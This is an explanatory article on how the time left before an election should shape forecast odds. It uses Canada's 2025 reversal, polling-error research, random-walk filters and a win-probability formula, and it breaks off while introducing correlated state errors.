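# Forecasting elections from polls: how the time left before the vote should shape the odds

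## What a poll measures and what a forecast predicts

An election forecast estimates how likely each candidate or party is to win. Newspapers, academics and independent websites publish forecasts, and most start from opinion polls, in which a pollster asks a sample of people how they would vote. Polls measure opinion at the time they are taken, and voters can change their minds before the election, so the same polls should give different odds depending on how much time is left. A party ten points ahead on the eve of the vote is far safer than one with the same lead a year earlier. The size of that difference depends partly on mathematics and partly on what happened in past elections, and forecasters still argue about both.

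### Canada, January to April 2025

Canadians elect their House of Commons in 343 districts, each won by the candidate with the most votes, and a party needs 172 seats for a majority. On 6 January 2025 the Liberal prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced that he would resign once his party had chosen a successor. On 20 January Éric Grenier, who runs the Poll Tracker for the public broadcaster CBC, had the Conservatives under Pierre Poilievre at 45% and the Liberals at 22%. *Projection Update* (Grenier, 2025) gave the Conservatives a likely range of 205 to 236 seats. Even its minimum, which allowed for massive error in the polls and in Grenier's own model, was 180.

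The projection site 338Canada, which the astrophysicist Philippe J. Fournier runs, similarly put the odds of a Conservative majority above 99% on 19 January, according to Cult MTL's *The Liberals are projected to win a majority in Canada's next federal* (2025). By April, the same article reports, the site put the odds of a Liberal victory at 99%. CBC also gave the Liberals a 98% chance on 16 April, up from 1% a few months before, according to FlowingData's *Sharp flip in probabilities of parties winning Canada election* (2025).

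In between, the Liberals had replaced Trudeau with Mark Carney, a former central banker, and Donald Trump had started a trade war with Canada and talked of annexing it. Elections Canada's *Report on the 45th General Election of April 28, 2025* (2025) records that Parliament was dissolved on 23 March and the vote took place on 28 April. The Liberals took 43.7% of the vote and the Conservatives 41.3% (Passafiume, *Elections Canada says more than 19.2M voters cast a ballot in federal*, 2025). The Liberals won 169 seats, three short of a majority, to the Conservatives' 144, and Carney stayed on as prime minister.

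An event with odds above 99% failed to happen 99 days later. Whether that was a terrible forecast depends on whether it was a forecast at all. A note below the odds on 338Canada's *Federal Projections* (2026) explains that they are the odds that would apply "if a general election were held today". Nearly the same note was still on 338Canada's *Châteauguay—Les Jardins-de-Napierville projection* (2026), a single-district page that the site updated this November. Both notes date from after the election, but Fournier described his work in the same way while the swing was under way. In *338 Sunday Update* on 23 February, Fournier (2025) wrote that the site's business was "analyzing the 'now' rather than speculating on an uncertain future".

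A snapshot, which forecasters also call a nowcast, is an estimate of how the vote would divide if the election took place today. A forecast is a prediction of the result on election day, with its uncertainty stated. The horizon, which political scientists tend to call lead time, is the number of days between the forecast and the election. In these terms, 338Canada's 99% was the win probability for a snapshot, with a horizon of zero. Forecasters don't always use the terms this way; 338Canada, for example, calls its seat numbers a "forecast" of an election held today in its own note.

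Fournier's February column shows what a snapshot leaves out. Several pollsters had asked how people would vote if Carney led the Liberals, and had found a possible rise in Liberal support. Fournier kept those polls out of the projection because the party had not yet chosen Carney as leader. That rule is defensible for a snapshot, but someone forecasting the election would have wanted to use the polls, since Carney might well be leader by election day.

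Readers often drop the "today" from the odds for an election held today. In July 2024, GZERO Media's *What's better than a poll* presented 338Canada's figure as a greater than 99% chance of the Conservatives winning the most seats in the next election, then scheduled for more than a year later. *Trudeau Resigns as Trade War Looms*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in January 2025, went further. It took early-January polls to mean a 98% probability of a Conservative government and called margins of error "insignificant" with the parties so far apart. It allowed that a new Liberal leader could shift the numbers, but still described a Conservative majority as almost certain unless Poilievre made major mistakes. *Poilievre's multiple paths to a majority*, published in Grenier's newsletter The Writ in the spring of 2024, was more careful, saying that Poilievre would win an election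 held that day but that much could change before the real one.

Turning the January snapshot into a forecast would have required knowing how much time was left before the vote, and nobody knew. The law set the election for 20 October 2025, but the opposition parties had promised to bring the government down once Parliament returned on 24 March, which pointed to a vote in the spring. On 19 January, election day could have been anywhere from about 100 to 274 days away. People who voted before election day, about 44% of voters in 2025 according to Elections Canada, had less time to change their minds.

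### The question pollsters ask

The standard vote-intention question is about a hypothetical election. In late February, Ipsos (2025) asked 1,000 Canadians to think of how they felt at that moment and name the party whose candidate they would be most likely to support "if a FEDERAL election were held tomorrow". It then asked those who were unsure which party they leaned towards. Ipsos did not ask people to predict how they would vote in two months' time, and it isn't obvious that they could.

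Some people name no party even when pressed, and how the pollster treats them affects the headline figures. In the Ipsos poll, 30.9% of all respondents chose the Liberals and 29.5% the Conservatives. Suppose that 18% of a sample like this one name no party. Pollsters usually drop them and recalculate the shares among the remaining 82%, which turns 30.9% and 29.5% into about 38% and 36%. This assumes that the undecided will either stay at home or divide as everyone else does, which may be wrong. Suppose two candidates are at 46% and 44%, with 10% undecided. The first candidate wins by two points if the undecided split evenly, but the race is tied if they split six to four for the second.

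A candidate's vote share is the percentage of votes they get. The margin is the difference between two candidates' vote shares, and the polling lead is the same difference in their support in a poll, both measured in percentage points. With only two candidates, one loses every point the other gains, so a one-point change in share changes the margin by two points. Confusing share with margin can easily cause an error of a factor of two.

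When more than two parties compete, one leading party's gain need not equal the other's loss. The Conservatives led by 23 points in Grenier's polling average of 20 January but finished 2.4 points behind, a change of more than 25 points in the margin. Their share fell by less than four points, while the Liberals' rose by almost 22. In net terms, most of the Liberal gain must have come from smaller parties and the undecided. The left-wing New Democratic Party, for instance, polled at about 17% in January and finished with 6.3%.

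Seats decide who governs, not votes. In Canada's 2021 election, the Conservatives won slightly more votes than the Liberals (33.7% to 32.6%) but far fewer seats (119 to 160). A win probability therefore needs a definition of winning. On election day in 2025, 338Canada gave the Liberals an 85% chance of winning the most seats and a 65% chance of winning a majority. They won the most seats but fell short of a majority.

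### Vote share and win probability

Vote share and win probability are both percentages, so they are often confused. In a two-candidate race, 60% of the vote is a landslide, with the winner 20 points ahead. A 60% win probability is not far from a coin toss, since the other candidate wins four times in ten. District results from 2025 illustrate odds of this size. 338Canada's *The Record So Far* (2025) lists 60 districts that the site had classed as toss-ups, and the nominal favourite won 33 of them, or 55%. In the 150 districts it had classed as safe, the favourite won 149.

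A forecast covers a range of possible vote shares on election day, some more likely than others. The expected vote share is the average of these possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. The standard deviation measures how widely they spread around that average and is roughly the size of a typical miss. Forecasters commonly assume that the possibilities follow a normal curve, a symmetric bell shape that peaks at the average. About 68% of outcomes then lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% within two.

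Suppose a candidate in a two-way race has an expected share of 52%, with a standard deviation of two points. Then 68% of the possible results lie between 50% and 54%. Half of the remaining 32% lie below 50%, where the candidate loses, so the win probability is 84%. If the election were much further off, a forecaster might keep the expected share at 52% but double the standard deviation to four points. The candidate would then lose if the result fell more than half a standard deviation below the expected share, and the win probability would drop to 69%. The expected result is the same in both cases, and support today may be too.

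If the forecast has a standard deviation of two points, a candidate with an expected vote share of 50.5% has a 60% chance of winning. A candidate with an expected share of 60% would lose only if the forecast missed by five standard deviations, which has a chance of less than one in a million under the normal curve. Forecasters should distrust a number that small, since extreme misses happen more often than the curve implies. A later section gives the general formula.

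The expected share on election day need not equal support today. A forecaster may think that a party's current support is unusually high or low and expect it to move part of the way back to normal. One reason to expect this is the fundamentals, which are conditions such as economic growth, presidential approval and time in office that forecasters use to predict results without asking anyone how they will vote. In Canada, a forecaster might have noted that the Liberals were seeking a fourth consecutive term after a long cost-of-living squeeze. That would have pointed the same way as the January polls, so fundamentals like these don't rule out a surprise.

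### Where the uncertainty comes from

Three things can separate a poll from a later result: error in measuring opinion now, drift, and shared polling error.

Two Canadian federal polls from January 2025 clearly show the error in measuring current opinion. A Léger poll centred on 12 January had the Conservatives at 47% and the Liberals at 21%, according to 338Canada's *About this Léger federal poll* (2025). Three days later, an EKOS poll had them at 39% and 28%. 338Canada (2025) ran each poll separately through its seat model, which gave the Conservatives 239 seats using Léger's numbers and 164, short of a majority, using EKOS's.

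Some disagreement between polls is inevitable because each pollster interviews a different sample. For a random sample of n people, the standard deviation of a share near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is about 1.3 points for Léger's 1,545 respondents. The margin of error is roughly twice that, here ±2.5 points, and a random sample's result should fall within that distance of the true share 19 times out of 20. Léger used an online panel rather than a random sample, so its margin is only a benchmark. The margin for EKOS was ±3.0 points.

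Combining the two samples' chance errors gives a standard deviation of about two points for the difference between the polls. The Conservative share actually differed by eight points, or four standard deviations, which sampling luck can't plausibly explain. Grenier passes on one possible explanation from the pollster David Coletto, which is that online panels keep reaching the same sort of people because they pay them to take part, while automated calls and text messages reach more of whoever happens to feel enthusiastic that week. Averaging many polls reduces errors of this kind, though the best way to average them isn't obvious.

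Drift is real change in voters' preferences between now and election day, and it is the obvious explanation for most of what happened in Canada. Even EKOS, the more favourable of the two polls for the Liberals, had the Conservatives 11 points ahead in mid-January. If EKOS was exactly right, the margin still moved by more than 13 points before the vote. Grenier's minimum of 180 Conservative seats was a serious attempt to allow for bad polling, but the Conservatives finished 36 seats below it. A somewhat larger allowance for polling error would have been the wrong fix, because the range described an election held in January. The pollster YouGov attached the same condition to its estimates for the 2025 election, publishing ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true figure "if the election were being held right now". Such a range can be accurate for an election held now and still be much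 too narrow for one three months away.

Shared polling error is the error common to most polls in an election. If supporters of one party are less willing to answer pollsters, for example, nearly every poll will understate that party's support, and so will an average of a hundred polls. The final 338Canada projection in 2025 had the Liberals ahead by four points, 43% to 39%, and they won by 2.4, which was a small miss. Other elections have had larger misses, and forecasters can't know the size or direction of a miss until the result is in.

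When the final polls differ from the election result, the polling may have been flawed, or voters may have changed their minds in the last few days. Telling which requires evidence beyond the result, such as interviews with the same people after they have voted. Before one Quebec provincial election, for example, the polls overestimated support for the Quebec Liberal Party. According to the Canadian magazine Policy Options, later analyses attributed most of the error to voters changing their minds.

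## Estimating where opinion stands today

A forecast based on polls starts with an estimate of current opinion, and a single poll gives a poor one. By chance alone, a poll of 1,000 people can be three points out on a party's share, which is more than support moves in many campaigns. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, the political scientist Simon Jackman (2005) calculated that a pollster would have to interview about 65,000 people before an event and another 65,000 after it to have a 95% chance of detecting a one-point change in support. With samples of the usual size, the chance is below one in ten. Even a four-point change takes about 4,000 interviews before and after the event to detect with 95% probability.

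### Pooling polls and adjusting for house effects

Combining polls can give a more precise estimate than any single poll. If two polls measure the same thing without bias, the best combination weights each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. In Jackman's example, one poll of 1,400 people puts a party at 53% and another of 2,500 people puts it at 50%. The larger poll gets nearly two thirds of the weight, so the pooled estimate is 51.1%. Its 95% interval runs from 49.5% to 52.6%, which is narrower than either poll's own interval.

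One polling firm's results often differ from other firms' in a lasting way, which is called a house effect (the "house" is the firm). The cause can be interviewing by phone rather than online, the wording and order of the questions, or the way the firm weights its respondents to match the population. Firms tend to keep the same methods, so the same bias recurs from poll to poll.

Jackman measured house effects in Australia's 2004 election. Australians rank the candidates, and pollsters report a "two-party-preferred" share, which divides the whole vote between the governing Liberal–National Coalition and Labor according to which of them each voter ranks higher. Between June and the October election, five organisations published 66 polls, which put the Coalition anywhere from 42% to 54%. That range is wider than the range of actual results in the 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences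 between organisations accounted for 41% of the variation. The Coalition won 52.7%, and Jackman used this result to estimate how far each organisation's polls tended to be from the truth:

| Organisation | Main method | House effect on Coalition share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ANU/ninemsn | Online, self-selected | −5.7 |
| Roy Morgan | Face to face | −4.9 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 |
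| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 |

Forecasters can't do this before the election, because a poll measures only the sum of true support and the house effect. If a forecaster raises the estimate of true support by two points and lowers every firm's house effect by two points, the model fits the polls exactly as well as before. Polls can therefore show how firms differ from each other, but not how far the firms as a group are from the truth. To get a snapshot, the forecaster has to assume something, such as that the house effects average zero. Jackman assumed this in a version of the paper written before the election, but the five house effects turned out to average −2.8 points. The forecaster can instead carry over each firm's house effect from the last election, but this fails for new firms and for any firm that has changed its methods.

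Current polling averages mostly rely on the first kind of assumption. Silver Bulletin, the site of the American forecaster Nate Silver, calculates an average and compares each firm's polls with it. It then shifts those polls part or all of the way towards the average, recalculates the average, and repeats the process until the results stabilize. A firm that has polled often gets nearly the full adjustment, while a firm with only one or two polls gets a small fraction of it, since its difference from the others may be due to chance. Firms with better records count for more in the average.

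The site also weights each poll by its sample size, its recency and the pollster's rating. Extra respondents add less weight than random-sampling theory implies. Silver's team also caps the total weight of any one firm, so that a firm publishing every day can't dominate the average.

These adjustments don't remove every false movement. In June 2026 readers asked G. Elliott Morris, who publishes a competing average, why the Democrats' lead on the generic ballot had fallen from seven points to five. (The generic ballot asks Americans which party they will support for the House of Representatives.) Morris (2026) replied in *Beware phantom poll swings (and how to spot them)* that the unrounded lead had fallen from 6.7 points to 5.5, so rounding had turned a drop of about one point into two. Part of the remaining point was probably real, but Morris thought much of it came from which firms happened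 to publish. Several that tend to show lower numbers for Democrats had released polls in the previous fortnight, while a New York Times/Siena poll with the Democrats ten points ahead was over a month old.

Forecasters must also decide how quickly old polls should drop out of the average. Silver Bulletin fits a smooth curve through the polls around each date. With too little smoothing, the curve follows stray polls, and with too much, it reacts late to real changes. The site picks the settings that best predict new polls over the following two weeks. This is a sensible test of how well an average follows the polls, but it can't detect an error that the old and new polls share.

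### A simple filter

Jackman's model gets the amount of smoothing from an explicit assumption about how opinion moves. True support today equals true support yesterday plus a small random step, which is equally likely to go up or down. The steps follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of ω (omega) points a day, so true support follows a random walk. Each poll is a noisy reading of it:

poll result = true support on that day + house effect + chance error

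Engineers use essentially the same method, called a Kalman filter, to track moving objects from unreliable measurements.

Suppose that after the last poll the estimate of support was m, with variance V. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) If k days pass without a poll, the best estimate is still m, because the steps are as likely to go one way as the other. But it is now less certain, and its variance has grown to P = V + kω². A new poll then arrives with result y, after subtracting the firm's house effect, and an error variance of s². The update is:

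K = P / (P + s²)

new estimate = m + K × (y − m)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

K is the fraction of the way the estimate moves towards the new poll. It is close to 1 if the old estimate was much more uncertain than the poll, and close to 0 if the poll is much more uncertain than the old estimate.

Suppose a candidate's estimated support is 52% with a standard deviation of one point, and ten days go by without a poll. If ω is 0.3 points, the variance grows from 1 to 1 + 10 × 0.09 = 1.9. A poll of 1,000 people then puts the candidate on 49%. The polling firm usually understates the candidate by one point, so y is 50%. The sampling variance for 1,000 people is 2.5, so K = 1.9 / (1.9 + 2.5) = 0.43. The estimate moves 43% of the way from 52% to 50%, which gives 51.1%. The new variance is 0.57 × 1.9 = 1.08, a standard deviation of just over one point. This is almost the same as ten days earlier,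 so the poll has roughly offset the uncertainty added since then.

The estimate depends on how volatile opinion is. The same poll would lower it to 51.4% if ω were only 0.1 points (K = 0.31), and to 50.7% if ω were 0.6 points (K = 0.65).

The same formula gives the weight of old polls. If a poll of this size arrives every day, K settles at a constant value and each new poll multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 1 − K, so a poll's weight halves about every 0.7 × s/ω days. With s at 1.6 points, that is about 11 days in the stable race (ω = 0.1) and just over two days in the volatile one (ω = 0.5). A ten-day-old poll would count for about half as much as today's in the stable race and about 4% as much in the volatile one.

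The forecaster can estimate ω from the polls themselves. If the polls vary by no more than sampling error and house effects would produce, opinion is probably stable. Jackman estimated ω, the house effects and 114 daily levels of support together. The Coalition was on 50.6% when the prime minister called the election on 29 August and on 52.8% by 16 September, with little movement after that. In the second-last week of the campaign, the 95% interval was never more than 3.5 points wide, which is about the precision a new poll of 3,000 people would give each day.

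These figures benefited from hindsight. Jackman forced the path of support to end at the actual result, and he used later polls as well as earlier ones to estimate support on each day. A forecaster in mid-campaign doesn't have the result or the later polls. The filter still works with past polls alone, but its stated precision holds only if the forecaster has the house effects right.

### How far polls miss

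To find out how large polling errors really are, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor in the United States between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign, to limit the effect of voters changing their minds. The typical error in a candidate's share was about 3.5 points. (This is a root mean square: square the errors, average them and take the square root.)

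That figure is easy to confuse with a margin of error. A poll of 800 people usually reports a margin of ±3.5 points, which implies a typical error of about 1.8 points. The actual errors were typically about twice that, so an accurate 95% margin would have been around ±7 points. These errors are in one candidate's share of the two-party vote. The typical error in the polling lead was double, about seven points.

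Presidential polls were the most accurate, with a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.7 for Senate races and 3.9 for governors' races. Random samples of the same sizes would have had errors of about two points in each case. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls and fewer than three quarters of the others.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues then split the error into the shared polling error, which is common to all polls in a race, and the scatter of individual polls around it. The average size of the shared error, ignoring direction, was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governors' races and 1.2 in presidential races. The scatter includes sampling error and anything else that makes polls of the same race differ. In an earlier draft, they put its standard deviation at 2.6 points for Senate and governors' races and 2.2 for presidential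 races. House effects count as scatter here because the model has no separate term for each polling firm. A model with such terms would divide the error somewhat differently.

Averaging polls reduces the scatter but not the shared error. If the shared error has a standard deviation of b and the scatter has a standard deviation of c, the average of n polls has a typical error of √(b² + c²/n), provided that the scatter is independent from poll to poll. For Senate races, an average absolute error of 2.1 points corresponds to a b of about 2.6 if the errors are normally distributed, and c is also about 2.6. One poll then has a typical error of 3.7 points, which matches the figure above. Averaging ten polls cuts this to 2.8, but averaging a hundred cuts it only to just over 2.6. If sampling were the only source of error, averaging ten polls would cut it to about 0.6. Someone who treats a polling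 average as one enormous random sample will therefore be far too sure of the snapshot and of any win probability based on it.

Polls share errors because most pollsters struggle to reach the same kinds of people and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. An unexpected turnout therefore throws them all off in the same direction. When polls overstated one party's candidate for senator, they also tended to overstate that party's candidate for governor or president in the same state, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no steady growth in shared error, even though the proportion of people who agree to answer US polls fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012.

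Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, also mention the worry that some pollsters adjust away results that look out of line with other polls, a practice known as herding. Herding would make the polls agree more closely without making them more accurate, so a forecaster can't safely take agreement as a sign that their shared error is small. Herding can't have dominated in the state polls, though, because they varied more than random sampling would produce.

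The errors roughly cancelled out between the parties across all the races from 1998 to 2014, but they often don't within a single year. Polls in the last two weeks overstated Democratic margins by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024, according to the *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. The average error was well under one point in the 2018 and 2022 midterms.

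The midterms of November 2026 broke that pattern. Generic-ballot polls in the last three weeks had the Democrats ahead by about nine points, but ten days after the vote they were on course to win by about 14 (Morris 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). Adjusting the 2026 polls for the error of 2024 would have moved them in the wrong direction. Morris attributes most of the 2026 error to pollsters misjudging which respondents would vote. In most of the high-quality polls, the people interviewed looked politically representative of the public.

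### When one side stops answering

Shared error can also change during a campaign. When a candidate has a bad week, their supporters may be less willing to talk to pollsters, an effect called differential nonresponse. Suppose the electorate is evenly divided between two candidates and 10% of each side answers polls. If one candidate does badly in a debate and only 9% of their supporters answer the following week, the polls will show that candidate at 9/19, or 47%, about five points behind, even though nobody has changed their mind.

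Barack Obama's first debate with Mitt Romney, on 3 October 2012, seems to have had this effect. Among registered voters, the Pew Research Center had Obama ahead by 51% to 42% in September and tied at 46% just after the debate. But the share who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for his opponent that year, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) points out that the rise in recalled McCain votes was as large as the swing to Romney. Either the debate had changed people's memories of 2008, or Pew had reached a more Republican sample.

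Two separate samples can't show which it was, but repeated interviews with the same people can. Gelman and colleagues had conducted such interviews through the Xbox gaming service. They analyzed 83,283 users who had answered at least once before the debate and who averaged about four interviews each. The panel was 93% male and very young, so they divided the electorate into thousands of groups by sex, age, race, education and state. They estimated support within each group using a model that also used data from similar groups, then weighted the groups by their share of the 2008 electorate.

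With this adjustment alone, Obama's share in the Xbox data fell six points in the four days after the debate, matching the slump in the published polls. When the researchers also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, the drop shrank to between two and three points. They had asked about these when people first joined, so the debate could not have distorted the adjustment by changing how people described themselves. Among people interviewed in both the week before and the week after the debate, only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched the other way. More moved from Obama to "other", which included the undecided.

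A RAND Corporation panel supports this reading. RAND questioned the same 3,666 people every week and about 80% answered, so the sample could change little. Obama's share of the two-party vote never fell below 51% in the panel, while in Pew's polls it fell from 55% to 48%.

A shift of two or three points in a candidate's share still moves the margin by four to six points, so the debate probably did matter. People who stop answering polls may also become less likely to vote, in which case the unadjusted polls would contain useful information about the result. Gelman and colleagues doubt this, partly because Democrats were answering as often as before by the third debate. Gelman and David Rothschild saw a similar pattern around the 2016 party conventions, when each side's supporters answered more polls after their own convention (*Don't believe the bounce*, 2016). *Remember that paper we wrote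 the mythical swing voter* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, credits Mark Palko with describing the mechanism earlier, in 2012.

Differential nonresponse is a serious problem for the filter, which assumes that chance errors are independent from one poll to the next. After the 2012 debate, most polls moved towards Romney together. A filter would have treated much of this shift as real movement in opinion. It would also have raised its estimate of ω, and so given the newest polls more weight when they were misleading. The best protection is for pollsters to weight by past vote or party as well as by demographics. However, weighting by current party can hide a real swing, because some people change their party and their vote at the same time.

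### Polling error or a change of mind

The simplest way to measure polling error is to subtract the election result from the polls. In *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, Stevenson (2026) compared final polling averages with early counts for Newsweek and found misses of more than nine points. But part of such a gap can be drift in opinion after the poll, as in Canada in 2025, and that part is likely to be larger for earlier polls.

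Researchers usually deal with this by using only polls from the last week or two and assuming that opinion stood still, which throws away most of the data. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues allowed for change along a roughly straight line. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, let opinion follow a random walk instead, as Jackman did. Theirs is a hidden Markov model, meaning that the quantity of interest is out of sight and its next value depends only on its present one. True preferences stay hidden throughout the campaign, except on election day, when the result gives what the authors call a "peek" at them. The model then works backwards from the result:

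support t + 1 days before the vote = support t days before + random step

poll result = support on that day + shared error + scatter

Take a single poll from t days before the vote. Its gap from the result combines the shared error, the scatter and t days of drift. Write σ for the usual size of shared errors, τ for the scatter and γ for the daily step. If there is no reason beforehand to expect an error in either direction, the fraction of the gap to put down to shared error is:

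σ² / (σ² + τ² + tγ²)

Suppose σ and τ are each two points, γ is 0.3 and the poll differs from the result by four points. For a poll taken ten days before the vote, the fraction is 0.45, so the best estimate of the shared error is 1.8 points. For a poll taken 90 days before, the estimate is 1.0 point. If opinion is twice as volatile, with γ at 0.6, the estimate from the 90-day poll falls to 0.4 points. A direct comparison that ignores drift would give the same estimate in all three cases.

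With many polls, the model can use the whole path of opinion over time. In Florida in 2016, for example, support shifted to Donald Trump late in the campaign, and the last few polls were fairly accurate. As Tierney and Volfovsky added older polls, the models that assumed static or straight-line opinion gave a higher and higher probability that the polls had overstated Hillary Clinton's support. The random-walk model kept most of its weight on the late polls and avoided that error. In Pennsylvania in 2008, many early polls had shown strong Republican support. When these were added, the static model estimated that the polls were biased towards the Republican, while the straight-line model estimated that they were biased towards the Democrat.

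This instability was common. In 67 of 221 state presidential contests (30%), the straight-line model's estimate of which candidate the polls had favoured changed with the number of days of polling included. The random-walk model's estimate changed in 17%. Tierney and Volfovsky also found that the straight-line method exaggerated shared error by about 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races. They still found that polls overstated Democratic support by about two points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, so late changes of mind don't fully explain those errors.

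The model estimates opinion poorly when it changes suddenly after the last polls. If γ is 0.3, three days of drift have a standard deviation of only half a point, so the model would attribute most of a real three-point move over the final weekend to polling error. It also leaves out undecided voters, which assumes that they divide like everyone else. And it gives each race a single shared error that stays fixed for the whole period. If one side's supporters stopped answering polls for two weeks, as Obama's apparently did in October 2012, the model would show that side's support falling and then recovering.

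## Turning a polling lead into a probability of winning

Forecasters can also use the random walk that helps them estimate current opinion to project it forward to election day. If opinion moves by a small random amount each day, opinion on election day is today's opinion plus all the daily changes still to come. Adding the shared polling error gives a simple formula for the win probability.

### The formula

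Take a race between two candidates in which whoever gets more votes wins. The formula needs four numbers:

- m is the expected final margin. If the forecaster doesn't expect either candidate to gain ground, this is simply the current polling lead.
- s is the standard deviation of one day's drift.
- h is the horizon in days.
- b is the standard deviation of the shared polling error.

All quantities except h are in points of margin. The daily steps in the last section were in points of vote share, so a step of 0.3 here equals a step of 0.15 there.

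The result is the sum of three things:

final margin = m + the next h daily steps + shared polling error

The steps and the polling error are as likely to help one candidate as the other, so the expected margin stays at m. If they are also independent of each other, their variances add. Each of the h steps contributes a variance of s² and the polling error contributes b², so the standard deviation of the final margin is √(s²h + b²).

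The candidate wins if the final margin is above zero. Under a normal curve, the chance of that depends only on how many standard deviations m is above zero:

win probability = Φ(m / √(s²h + b²))

The Greek letter Φ (phi) stands for the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

The uncertainty from drift is s√h, so it grows with the square root of time. Random steps go both ways and mostly cancel out. If s is 0.3 points, the standard deviation after 100 days is 0.3 × √100 = 3 points, whereas 100 steps in the same direction would move the margin by 30 points. The standard deviation takes 400 days to reach six points. This assumes that each step is independent of the ones before. If opinion tends to return to some level after moving away from it, which a later section considers, uncertainty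 grows more slowly.

### An unchanged polling lead

Suppose a candidate has a constant three-point polling lead, with s = 0.3 and b = 4. The last column shows what the formula would give if the polls had no shared error.

| Days left | Standard deviation from drift | Total standard deviation | Win probability | Win probability if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 70% | 76% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 73% | 84% |
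| 30 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 76% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 77% | nearly 100% |

The candidate's chances improve even though the polls do not change, because the opponent has less time to catch up. But they improve by only seven percentage points in 200 days, since most of the uncertainty comes from polling error, which waiting does not reduce. A forecaster who ignored polling error would move the same candidate from moderate favourite to near-certain winner over that period.

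Even on the eve of the vote, the win probability can't rise above Φ(m/b), which is 77% here. To have a 95% chance, a candidate would need a polling lead of about 6.6 points on the eve of the vote, or 9.6 points with 200 days to go.

Drift and polling error contribute equally to the uncertainty when s²h = b². In this example that happens about 178 days before the election, and after that polling error contributes more. If opinion were twice as volatile, with s at 0.6, drift would contribute more until about 44 days before the election, and the three-point polling lead at 200 days would give a 63% chance of winning.

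For a party ten points ahead, the formula gives a win probability of 99% on the eve of the vote and 92% a year earlier. If s is 0.6, the year-earlier probability drops to 79%. The win probability for an early polling lead therefore depends heavily on s, which forecasters have to estimate from past campaigns.

The value of 4 for b is a round number, but AAPOR's figures for the last three US presidential elections make it plausible. Some forecasters allow for more. In *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, Gelman, Goodrich and Han (2024) describe the model they built for The Economist's forecast that year. Gelman says in a reply to a reader that even on election day the model leaves about 2.5 points of uncertainty about the average bias of the national polls. This is presumably in vote share, since the model works in shares, so it would be about five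 points of margin.

The formula also treats today's polling average as free of chance error. Correcting this means adding the variance of that error under the square root. If the error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the win probability at 100 days falls only from 73% to 72%. If the race has a single poll of 800 people, random sampling alone gives the polling lead a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the win probability would be 69%.

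### Close races

A change in the expected margin affects the win probability most near a tie, because a margin of zero then falls near the centre of the normal curve, where the curve is highest. There, each extra point of expected margin raises the win probability by about 40 divided by the total standard deviation, in percentage points. If the standard deviation is four points, a one-point polling lead raises the win probability from 50% to about 60%. Going from a ten-point to an eleven-point lead adds less than half a percentage point.

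On 1 September 2020 the Economist's model forecast that Joe Biden would get 54% of the two-party vote and gave him an 87% chance of winning. Gelman and colleagues, in their 2020 article on election forecasts, reproduce this probability with a short calculation. The Electoral College chooses the president, and nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there. Biden's support was spread inefficiently across the states, so they assumed he needed 51.7% of the national vote to win. With a standard deviation of two points, his win probability is Φ((54 − 51.7) / 2) = Φ(1.15), or about 87%.

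If the expected share were 53.5% instead, the win probability would be Φ(0.9), or about 82%. Half a point of vote share changes the win probability by about six percentage points. Nobody can forecast a vote to within half a point, so a six-point difference between two forecasts' win probabilities means very little. Gelman and colleagues point out that one percentage point of win probability corresponds to only about 0.1 points of vote share, and that publishing the probability to a decimal place is meaningless.

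The odds are just as sensitive to the assumed uncertainty. If the expected share stays at 54% but the standard deviation rises from two points to three, Biden's chance of winning falls to just under 78%.

Biden's expected vote share in this example was some way above the 51.7% he needed for an even chance. Had it been exactly 51.7%, an extra half point would have raised his chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Near the end of the 2024 campaign, Gelman offered the rule of thumb that, in close races, a change of ten percentage points in the probability of winning corresponds to about 0.4 points of vote share. If Kamala Harris needed 51.6% of the national vote for an even chance, an expected share of 52% would make her a 60–40 favourite. If one forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance and another gives 60%, they may therefore still expect almost the same vote share.

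Gelman's rule implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points of vote share, which is reasonable for the last days of a campaign. Months earlier, the standard deviation might be three points, and the same change in the odds would require a shift of about 0.8 points in vote share.

### Many states

A single national threshold is a shortcut. A full forecast of the Electoral College has to cover every state, and the hard part is deciding how strongly the errors in different states are correlated.

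Forecast errors in different states are likely to go in the same direction. When opinion moves, it tends to move in most states at once, and a polling method that fails in one state will probably fail in others with similar voters. In 2016, for example, polls in several midwestern states overstated Hillary Clinton's support. Gelman and colleagues report that this was partly because the samples included too many highly educated voters and pollsters didn't correct for it.

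A simple way to represent this is to split each state's error into a national part, which is the same everywhere, and a local part:

error in a state = national error + local error

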